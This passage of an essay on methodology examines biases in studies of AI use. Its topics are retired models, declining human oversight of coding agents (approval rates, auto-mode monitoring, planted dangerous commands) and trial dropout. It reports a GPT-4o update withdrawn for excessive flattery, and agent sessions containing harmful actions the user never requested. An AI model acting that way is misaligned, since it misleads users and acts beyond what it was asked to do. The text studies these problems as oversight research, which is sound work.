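Carhart and colleagues found that the annual bias grew from 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples to about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. They attribute this to funds' tendency to close after several poor years rather than one. Each year's return therefore counts in several reviews of whether to close the fund. A return from the final year of a sample has been through only one of those reviews, while a return from ten years earlier has been through all of them. If companies drop AI models after long periods of poor results, the oldest parts of a performance history will likewise overstate performance the most.

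Usage data for AI models show some survivorship bias. Zhang, Zhang and Xu tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. Leading versions still on sale a year after release had typically lost 91% of their early share of usage. Including data from versions withdrawn sooner raised the estimated loss to about 97%.

The parallel with funds fails where the reasons for withdrawal differ. Funds tend to disappear because they perform poorly, but a company may withdraw a good model because it costs too much to run. Public rankings can also consider price when removing models. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, may retire a model if more than three companies offer better ones at the same price or less, according to a rule quoted in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Companies also retire popular models. In the three-model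 example, withdrawing the strongest model and losing its users would lower the average from 60 to 55, so researchers need to know which models were withdrawn, and why, to tell the direction of the bias.

The timing also differs between products. On OpenRouter, the typical version had 2.5% of its peak share left when its developer announced a retirement date, so most customers had already moved. Zhang, Zhang and Xu point out that companies usually change the default model in their own apps as soon as they release a new one. Nearly all participants in a study of ordinary ChatGPT users may therefore change models on the same day.

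### Leaving a model without leaving AI

Retention figures for a single model count people who switch to another model as lost. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) calculates such figures from OpenRouter's records. It groups each model's users by the month they started and measures what share were active in later months, including those who returned after a break.

Most cohorts shrank quickly, but a few held up better. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in month five, as were about 40% of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The most extreme case was GPT-4o Mini. People who started using it at its launch in July 2024 stayed at a much higher rate than any later group. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that these early users had found the first model able to do a particular job and had built their systems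 around it. This is a hypothesis, because they could not see the text of any request. They also say later Claude and Gemini cohorts did much worse, but their data end in November 2025, when most of those cohorts had not yet reached a fifth month.

Some people came back to models they had left. Among those who started using DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, retention rose around the third month, and a later DeepSeek model showed a similar rise. Aubakirova and colleagues call this a "boomerang effect" and suggest that users had tried other models and found DeepSeek better for their purposes. The retention curves would look the same if these users had paused a project instead. OpenRouter could check whether they had used other models in the meantime, because its records identify the model used for each request.

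Suppose 100 people start using a model, and five months later 40 still use it, 45 use other models and 15 use no AI. The model's retention is 40%, but 85% of the original users still use AI. If the company then withdraws the model, its retention falls to zero, even if all 85 people keep using AI through other models. A person who changes models every few months may rely on AI as much as ever.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu examined 277 applications built on OpenRouter models and found that older models declined mostly because applications replaced them with newer versions. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest. The sample includes only applications whose pages the Internet Archive had saved at least three times, so it probably misses many that closed early.

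### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. In August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, then restored it after users objected. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

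The 0.1% figure is weak evidence of how many people preferred GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported that only paying subscribers could use the menu for choosing a model, so people on the free plan could not have picked it. If one user in twenty had access to the menu, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. The figure also excludes anyone who had left ChatGPT after the first removal.

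Some users strongly preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged that some subscribers liked its warmth and had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Many described a relationship built over long use or disputed that the newer models were adequate replacements. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote that "GPT lost ALL its soul". These posts can't show how common such feelings were, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag and one person could post many times.

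A strong preference does not prove that the model served these users well. Wu recounts that OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later presented GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. Suppose researchers had measured emotional reliance among ChatGPT users before and after the retirement and found that it fell. The new model might have discouraged such reliance, or the most attached users might have shifted their reliance to another company's chatbot. The researchers would have to follow the people who left to find out which.

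### Changes under the same name

The model answering a user can also change while the one they selected is still in service. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. A study of GPT-4o users that autumn could have included replies from other models in the conversations that matter most for emotional reliance.

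In September 2025, Facchini asked four models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university (*Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026). A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth had the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly. The retired models' successors showed the same kind of bias, but to different degrees. The audit had no human participants, but a study of people using these four models would have faced the same changes.

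Public rankings also lose models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena had officially retired 47 models and, without announcing it, had almost stopped showing another 205 to voters. These losses affected 80% of proprietary models and 89% of fully open-source ones. Old votes still count in the rankings, but voters' requests have changed. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

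Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model *i* a strength πᵢ and sets the chance that it beats model *j* at

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

If A wins two-thirds of its votes against B, and B wins two-thirds of its votes against C, then A has four times C's strength. The formula predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, even if voters never compare them directly.

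This inference can fail if the tasks change. In one simulation, the tasks shifted gradually from a type on which model B beat model D 90% of the time to a type on which B beat D only 20% of the time. Removing D halfway through, before the later tasks on which it did better, changed the ranking of all four models. The win rates were invented, so the simulation does not show how wrong the real ranking is.

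The formula also needs a chain of comparisons linking old models to new ones. If no old model has ever been compared with a new one, multiplying the strength of every new model by ten leaves all the predictions within each group unchanged, so the votes cannot show which group is better.

### Linking old and new results

Studies of people need a similar connection between models. Researchers first have to record which model produced each result, along with the date, product and settings. The model's name alone is not enough, since *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's behaviour changed between June and August under the same identifier. One component of its bias halved while another stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. Running the same test questions at regular intervals would help reveal such shifts.

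Old results should stay available after a model is withdrawn. *M-GATE* (2026), a ranking of language models, never removes a model it has tested. It freezes the scores and labels them with the version of the test that produced them. But by default the page lists only models released in the past 12 months, so readers have to change a filter to see older ones.

Before the old model is withdrawn, researchers should have the same people use both models on comparable tasks. Each person's starting model should be chosen at random, so that practice does not favour either one. OpenAI's products sometimes make this overlap possible. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can keep some older models for a limited transition period. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that retired models remain available through the API, which lets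 programmers connect their own software to a model.

However, the version in the API may not be the one people were using. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from the API four days after the retirement. The newest dated version still available was from November 2024, so a researcher who waited could no longer test the model people had used in 2025.

The overlap lets researchers link the two sets of results. Suppose participants score an average of 60 in January and 62 in March with the old model. In March they also try the new model and average 70, and by June they average 73 with it.

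| Month | Old model | New model | Linked series |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | – | 60 |
| March | 62 | 70 | 62 |
| June | – | 73 | 65 |

The linked figure for June is 73 − (70 − 62) = 65. Of the 13-point rise since January, 8 points came from changing the model and 5 from changes while people were using the same model. A manager measuring how much the work has improved needs the full 13-point rise, but a researcher studying whether people have become better at using an assistant should start from the 5 points that came without a model change.

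Matched-model price indices work in the same way. They compare each product's price only with its own price in the previous period, then chain these changes together. If a shop replaces a £400 phone with a better one at £500, the index does not record a 25% price rise.

### What linking cannot recover

A matched series omits the changes that a new model brings. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability fell by 71% a year, but a matched-model index of the same market fell by only 14%, and it rose by 11% when they weighted models by use. Most of the fall came from new models that offered more for the money, while the prices of existing models rarely changed. In a study of people, the overlap measures the jump between models only on tasks that both can attempt, so it misses work that people start to bring to an assistant because the new model can do it.

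The link also assumes that the gap between the models stays the same. People who have used the old model for a year may have habits that suit it, so the new one may do worse in the first week than it would after a month. A longer overlap would help, if the company allows it.

People who leave before the overlap are missing from its data. Suppose 30% of users quit when the company announces the withdrawal, and the other 70% score 8 points higher with the new model. If those who quit would have scored 10 points lower with it, the average gain across all users would be only 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.6 points. Researchers could invite the people who quit to try the new model, but some will refuse.

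Errors also build up with each replacement. If a study links four successive models and each of the three links has a standard error of 2 points, the links alone give the series a standard error of about 3.5 points. A linked improvement of 5 points would then be compatible with no improvement.

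## Does human oversight of AI improve with experience?

Researchers can lose track of how well people supervise a model even when the model stays the same, because someone may keep using an assistant but stop checking its work. The quality of oversight is the share of consequential AI errors, including those in work that nobody looked at, that people catch and correct. An error is consequential if leaving it uncorrected would do real harm, as with a command that deletes a customer's data.

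Few studies measure the share of dangerous actions that users catch. Most count approvals, interruptions or reviews, which software can log automatically. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Suppose 3 of every 100 requested actions are dangerous. A user who rejects those three and a user who rejects three at random both approve 97%, but the first catches every dangerous action and the second catches, on average, 3% of them. The figure also leaves out people who have turned the prompts off, and about a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

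Self-reports cannot replace measurements of how well people oversee AI. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

The best-known data on oversight and experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee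 Claude, but do so by watching and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each step.

Both trends cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Nobody in the data could have used the tool for more than 152 days, so reaching 750 sessions required an average of about five a day or more. Someone who started two sessions every day would have reached only about 300. The most experienced group therefore consists entirely of very heavy users, while the newest group includes almost everyone who tried the tool.

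Selection alone could produce the rise in auto-approval. Suppose a fifth of newcomers are heavy users who auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the start, and the rest are lighter users who auto-approve 15%. If everyone counts equally, the early average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%. If only the heavy users reach 750 sessions before the study ends, the average at that point is 40%, even though no one's behavior has changed.

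Some people almost certainly did change their behavior, however, because Claude Code asked for approval by default and users had to choose a different setting to auto-approve everything. Anthropic notes that part of the rise may reflect people adjusting the tool to their preferences as they get to know it. It also interprets the gradual increase as a sign of steadily growing trust, but a gradual loss of cautious users would produce the same pattern. As with success rates, Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by checking how often the people who reached 750 sessions had auto-approved in their first 50.

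The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret. Users who approve each action can object at the prompt, but once they switch to auto-approval they have to interrupt instead. Switching therefore increases interruptions even if users object just as often as before. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also bring harder tasks. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help.

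Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions accompanied better results among staff, whereas Anthropic treats more interruptions by customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but testing them would require counting errors separately.

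Later figures will not be comparable with these, because in August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, software reviews each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. A new user who never sees an approval prompt may simply have kept the default settings.

### Errors in work that nobody opens

In medical research, verification bias occurs when only some patients, often those who test positive, have the further examination that shows whether they are ill. The test's apparent accuracy then depends on who had that examination. The same problem arises when a company learns about AI errors only from the outputs that people review.

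Suppose an assistant produces 100 faulty outputs. Reviewers open 60 of them and catch the fault in 48. Some months later, the assistant produces another 100 faulty outputs, but reviewers open only 30 and catch 27.

| Period | Faulty outputs | Opened | Caught | Share of opened faults caught | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 48% |
| Later | 100 | 30 | 27 | 90% | 27% |

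At first, reviewers open 60% of the faulty outputs and catch 80% of the faults in them, which is 48% of all faults. Later, they open 30% and catch 90% of the faults in those, which is 27% of all faults. A company that examines only opened outputs will think its reviewers have improved, although they now miss 73 of every 100 faults, up from 52.

The reviewers may not have become more skilled. If they are short of time and open only the outputs that look wrong, they will see only the faults that are easy to catch. But opening fewer outputs can also be sensible. Suppose 20 of the 100 faults are serious and the 30 outputs opened later include all 20. Reviewers who catch 90% of those stop 18 serious faults, compared with about 10 if they had opened 60% of outputs at random and caught 80%. The measure of oversight should therefore count serious errors instead of all errors.

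A similar problem affects one of Anthropic's arguments for auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, mostly for harmless reasons, harmful sessions would be slightly more common in auto mode, with 7.2 for every 6.3 under manual approval.

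### The same reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

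Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers got used to approving the agents' work and inspected it less closely. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But if the agents had improved, their code would also have been approved more often and attracted fewer comments, and companies updated all four main agents during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality, so the study cannot show whether reviewers caught a larger or smaller share of its faults.

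Yu and colleagues also included only people with at least ten reviews, which excluded 84% of the 2,494 reviewers in the data and left 400. Some of the excluded reviewers may have disliked the agents' code and stopped looking at it. The data contain only completed reviews, so someone who began accepting AI-written code without reviewing it would disappear from the data, even though that is the most complete loss of oversight.

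### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Medicine has better outcome measures. One is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that endoscopists who regularly used AI became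 less attentive without it.

This tests doctors' unaided skill, not how well they correct the software. It still matters for oversight because a doctor who searches less carefully may miss what the software misses.

The study included 19 endoscopists, each with more than 2,000 previous colonoscopies, and excluded anyone who did not perform examinations in both periods. Doctors leaving therefore cannot explain the fall in detection rates, but much of it came from a few people. The five women's rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is compatible with no change. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

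The two periods involved different patients. Those examined later were more often men, which should raise detection, but slightly younger, which should lower it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but could not account for every difference between the periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

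Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so the detection rate can't separate their skill from how common adenomas were. If 40% of the earlier patients had an adenoma, the doctors detected adenomas in 71% of those patients. They would have done equally well in the later period if about 32% of patients had one.

The detection rate with AI switched on somewhat supports this explanation. After AI was introduced, that rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by about 8 points, so one might have expected around 36%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, the heavier workload affected all examinations, or the doctors' attention declined so much that the software could not make up for it. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities.

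Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thought the near-doubling of examinations might have caused the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but described it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool reliably does it and turn their attention elsewhere. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI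 is absent or wrong. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed doctors for longer, observing 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. The researchers found no clear change between the first and last periods in how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%.

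The rate appeared to rise from 31.9% to 36.3% among the seven less experienced doctors, but some of them did very few examinations in the last period. The published counts for each doctor show how much this affects the result.

| Less experienced doctors | Before AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four with at least 82 examinations in the last period | 37.5% (142 of 379) | 38.8% (163 of 420) |
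| Three with at most 25 examinations in the last period | 24.7% (74 of 299) | 17.9% (10 of 56) |
| All seven | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

The overall detection rate rose by 4.4 points, although it rose by only 1.3 points in one group and fell in the other. The three doctors with lower detection rates did 44% of the examinations before AI and 12% after its removal, so they lowered the later average much less. Pedersen and colleagues also found no clear change when they used a statistical model to adjust for differences between doctors and patients. Those three doctors did only 56 of the later examinations, so a real loss of skill among them would be hard to detect.

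The Norwegian and Polish results do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after AI is removed. The less experienced doctors also had many months to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year study at one Japanese hospital by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors with high initial detection rates maintained better performance, and those with low initial rates did not change significantly. But doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, and *Reply to Henry and East* acknowledges that this makes the effects hard to separate.

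In the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in an equally large group examined with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura replies that the gap is due to unmeasured differences between patients, since the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and doctors should not need AI to see them. If Henry and East are right, a doctor's detection rate could rise while oversight of the most consequential errors got worse.

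### Auditing what reviewers miss

The most direct remedy for verification bias is to have experts check a random sample of the outputs reviewers did not open, along with some they opened and passed. Suppose an assistant produces 10,000 outputs. Reviewers open 2,000, find faults in 90 and pass the other 1,910. Auditors then check 191 of the passed outputs and find one fault, which implies about 10 among all 1,910. They also check 400 of the 8,000 unopened outputs and find eight faults, which implies about 160 among the 8,000.

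The estimated total is 90 + 10 + 160 = 260 faults, so reviewers caught about 35% of them. Without the audit of unopened outputs, the estimated share caught would have been 90%. The 35% estimate is imprecise because eight faults in 400 outputs is compatible with anything from about 70 to 310 among all the unopened ones. The share caught could therefore lie between 22% and 53%, even ignoring the uncertainty about passed outputs. Auditors can improve precision by checking more of the high-risk outputs, as long as they weight the results to account for how often they sampled each kind.

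*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI, uses this kind of weighting, counting each sampled event in proportion to the number of similar events it represents. Senior reviewers recheck a random 10% of the items not already selected for their review. The annotators do not know which AI system or form of oversight they are judging, so their expectations are less likely to affect the results. A sample of 150 events is expected to measure the difference between two forms of oversight to within about 9 percentage points.

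Audits are inefficient when serious errors are rare. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 400 will almost always contain none. Researchers can instead plant errors, which also lets them know exactly how many there were to catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

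The decline suggests fatigue, but selection may have contributed. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading them would have reached 50 sooner, so they may have made up a larger share of those who saw the command late. Testers might also have been more careful if their own projects had been at risk. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product, so it would be valuable for outside researchers to replicate it.

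Planted errors can also make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites research on visual search in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. If researchers plant errors in one of every ten outputs but real errors occur in one of every thousand, the test may keep reviewers more alert than usual. Researchers should therefore make planted errors rare and similar to real ones, and also audit natural errors when possible.

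A study that follows only people who still review AI outputs can miss a decline in oversight. Suppose 100 reviewers receive equal numbers of faulty outputs and catch half of the faults. Six months later, 60 are still reviewing and catch 60%, while 40 accept everything unread. The active reviewers seem to have improved, but the original group now catches only 36% of the faults (0.6 × 60%). Researchers should keep all 100 in the calculation and continue auditing the work that the 40 accept.

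Those 40 people may have handed the checking to software. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, so switching to it could reduce human oversight while also letting fewer dangerous commands through. This would look like a failure in a study that counted only the errors people catch, while a study that counted only harm would miss that people had stopped checking. Researchers need to report separately the errors caught by people, those caught by software, and those missed by both.

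## What can a randomised trial show when participants stop using the tool?

The analysis of a randomised trial should also include people who stop using the assistant. Because chance decides who gets an assistant, the two groups differ at the start only by luck. They stay comparable as long as the researchers measure everyone, including people who never open the assistant and people who give it up after a week.

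When participants stop using the assistant, the effect of offering it can shrink, but researchers can still estimate that effect without bias. The estimate could be biased if the researchers left those participants out of the analysis, or if those participants also stopped supplying data.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment

Microsoft ran a trial of this kind with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI features to Outlook, Teams and Word and is separate from the Bing Copilot chatbot that Hicke and Tomlinson studied. Starting between September 2023 and April 2024, each firm gave licences to a random selection of its participants. Microsoft then used telemetry to track participants with and without licences for up to 24 weeks, so the researchers could observe workers who ignored Copilot as easily as those who used it every day.

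About 91% of the workers with a licence used Copilot at least once, but the share using it in a given week peaked at 55% and later fell to about 37%.

Five firms left the experiment early. Each firm's licensed and unlicensed workers left together, so the comparison within the remaining firms stayed fair, although the results for the last weeks come from fewer firms. The researchers also analysed Word use only among people who had used it regularly before the experiment. This did not disturb the randomisation, because a licence cannot change what someone did before receiving it.

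Participants had been spending an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. To estimate the effect of a licence, the researchers compared how much each group's hours changed:

effect of the offer = (change with a licence) − (change without a licence).

The licences saved workers an average of 1.3 hours a week, with a standard error of 0.19. Comparing only the hours after the licences arrived would also have given an unbiased estimate, but a less precise one, because some people handle far more email than others. The 1.3 hours is an intention-to-treat effect, so the average includes the 9% of licensed workers who never used Copilot.

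The saving appeared in the first month and persisted throughout the study, even though weekly use fell by about a third from its peak. If every week of use saved the same amount, the average saving would also have shrunk by about a third. If it shrank by less, the people who stopped had probably been saving little, or those who continued had learned to save more.

### From the offer to regular use

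A worker who plans to use Copilot every week would want to know how much time regular users save. The researchers defined regular users as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks after their firm handed out licences. They estimated the effect on these people by using random assignment as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes whether people use a tool but has no other connection with the outcome.

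The method sorts workers by whether they would use Copilot regularly under each assignment. Some, whom economists call compliers, would do so only if the experiment gave them a licence. Others would do so even in the control group, where some workers obtained licences anyway. The rest would not use it regularly in either group.

Assignment changes regular use only among compliers. If it affects email time only by changing regular use, the whole difference between the two groups must come from them. Let p be the compliers' share of all workers and L the average effect on them. Then

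effect of the offer = p × L, so L = (effect of the offer) / p.

Nobody can identify individual compliers, but their share, p, equals the proportion of regular users in the licensed group minus the proportion in the control group. The published estimates imply p was about 0.36, so L was 1.29 / 0.36, or about 3.6 hours a week, which is 31% of the time participants had been spending on email.

The calculation requires several assumptions besides random assignment:

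- Assignment must raise regular use, as it clearly did here.
- Nobody may do the reverse and use Copilot regularly only if assigned to the control group. This seems safe to assume.
- One worker's licence must not affect another worker's email. The researchers found no significant difference between workers with many licensed colleagues and those with few, but even the first group had licences among only 37% of their close colleagues, on average.
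- Assignment must affect email time only by making people regular users. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.

### When occasional users benefit too

The exclusion restriction probably fails in the Copilot experiment. Someone who used Copilot every week for 11 weeks and then quit would not count as a regular user, because they would have used it in fewer than half of the 24 weeks. Any time they saved would still add to the effect of the offer, and the calculation would attribute it to regular users.

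Suppose 36 of every 100 workers with a licence use Copilot regularly, 55 use it occasionally and 9 never use it, while nobody in the control group has it. The offer effect is 1.3 hours in all three rows below, so the instrumental-variable estimate is also the same.

| Hours saved by each occasional user | Hours really saved by each regular user | Instrumental-variable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
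| 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

If occasional users saved some time but no more than regular users did, the true saving for regular users was between 1.4 and 3.6 hours. It would be more than 3.6 hours if occasional users lost time learning a tool they then gave up.

The latest version of the analysis, which defines use more broadly, reports that in the second half of the experiment, the 80% of licensed workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email. The earlier figure was 3.6 hours, but the new one spreads the saving over many more people, so the drop does not mean that Copilot had become less useful. If hardly anyone in the control group used Copilot, the new figure implies an offer effect of about 1.6 hours a week (0.8 × 2) in those months, so the average saving does not seem to have shrunk as weekly use fell.

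The size of the saving also depends on what counts as email time. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report covering more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found that people who used Copilot at least once a week spent half an hour (18%) less reading email. The larger figures come from whole email sessions, which include gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages. A worker who used to check email every ten minutes and now deals with it in one sitting would show a large fall in session time, even if the reading took as long as before. Copilot users did condense their email into fewer sessions, so some of the 3.6 hours may be time they were already spending on other work.

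According to the companion report, the long-run effect will probably fall between the effect of the offer and the effect on regular users. That would happen if more workers became regular users and benefited about as much as the first ones. But weekly use fell during the experiment, and late adopters may benefit less. The long-run effect could also exceed both estimates if firms reorganise their work around AI.

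### Comparing heavy users with everyone else

A simpler comparison, between regular users and all the other workers, discards the randomisation because workers chose how much to use Copilot. Those who had read more email before the experiment later used Copilot slightly less than others with otherwise similar work habits. Regular users might therefore have spent less time on email than their colleagues even if Copilot had no effect.

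The firm someone worked for explained about 26% of the variation in how often people used Copilot, compared with 12% for their own earlier work habits. Differences between heavy and light users therefore partly reflect differences between firms.

Suppose Copilot has no effect on time spent on email. Of 100 workers with a licence, 40 become regular users and spend 10 hours a week on email, while the other 60 spend 13 hours, as both groups did before. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that Copilot saves regular users 3 hours a week. But the average for all 100 workers is 11.8 hours, the same as in a control group with the same mix of people. The estimated effect of the offer is therefore zero, and so is the instrumental-variable estimate, which divides that effect by the share of compliers.

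### The 5 percent problem

Studies of educational software often report results for the students who used it most. *The 5 Percent Problem* (Holt, 2024) examined the evidence for four online maths programmes. *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024), which summarises that evidence, reports that students who used the programmes as recommended gained 0.26 standard deviations with Khan Academy, 0.20 with DreamBox, 0.22 with i-Ready and 0.14 with IXL. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. But only about 5% of students used the programmes as recommended (4.7% in the Khan Academy study).

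If the other 95.3% of students in that study gained nothing, the average gain was 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.012 standard deviations. If they gained 0.02 each, the average was about 0.03. In both cases, a school that gave everyone an account and expected a gain of 0.26 would see far less.

The programme may not have caused all of the gain among the 5% either. Holt notes that these students tend to come from higher-income families and to have already been doing well. Researchers can adjust for earlier test scores, but a student who completes every recommended session may also be more motivated or get more help at home.

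The way a programme works can cause low use. Holt's article in the magazine Education Next describes a case in which few students watched the explanatory videos because the software counted watching as a hint and deducted points. An evaluation that leaves out students who avoided the videos would miss this fault.

A randomised trial would give a fair estimate of the effect of offering the programme, but it might reveal little about the effect of using it. If assignment raises the share of students who use the programme as recommended by only 5 percentage points, the instrumental-variable calculation multiplies both the effect of the offer and its standard error by 20. An offer effect of 0.01 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.02 becomes an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.4, which is compatible with a huge benefit or serious harm. The calculation also multiplies any gains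 among students who used the programme less than recommended and counts them as gains for the few who followed the recommendation.

AI tutors can have the same problem. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring programme in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

### Khan Academy with an AI tutor

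Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that offers hints and asks questions instead of giving answers. Over two school years, they randomly assigned grades at 18 Tennessee middle schools to use them in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which included other maths software in 14 of the schools.

Some students left the programme's remedial sessions because their maths had improved enough, and by the last term 40% of the sample had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept these students in the analysis, using test scores that the district collected from everyone. Dropping them would have removed many of the students who had gained the most.

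Suppose the programme group and the control group each have 100 students. In the programme group, 20 students gain 10 points and the other 80 gain 2. In the control group, 20 similar students gain 4 points and the other 80 gain 2. The average gains are 3.6 and 2.4, so the programme adds 1.2 points. But if everyone who gains at least 8 points leaves the sessions and is left out of the analysis, the programme group's average falls to 2 while the control group's stays at 2.4, and the programme appears to harm students even though it helps them.

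The real data showed some signs of this selection. Among all the students, the programme group started 0.04 standard deviations behind the control group, which could be due to chance. Among those still in remedial sessions, the starting gap was 0.09 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, excluding the students who had left barely changed the estimated effect in this case.

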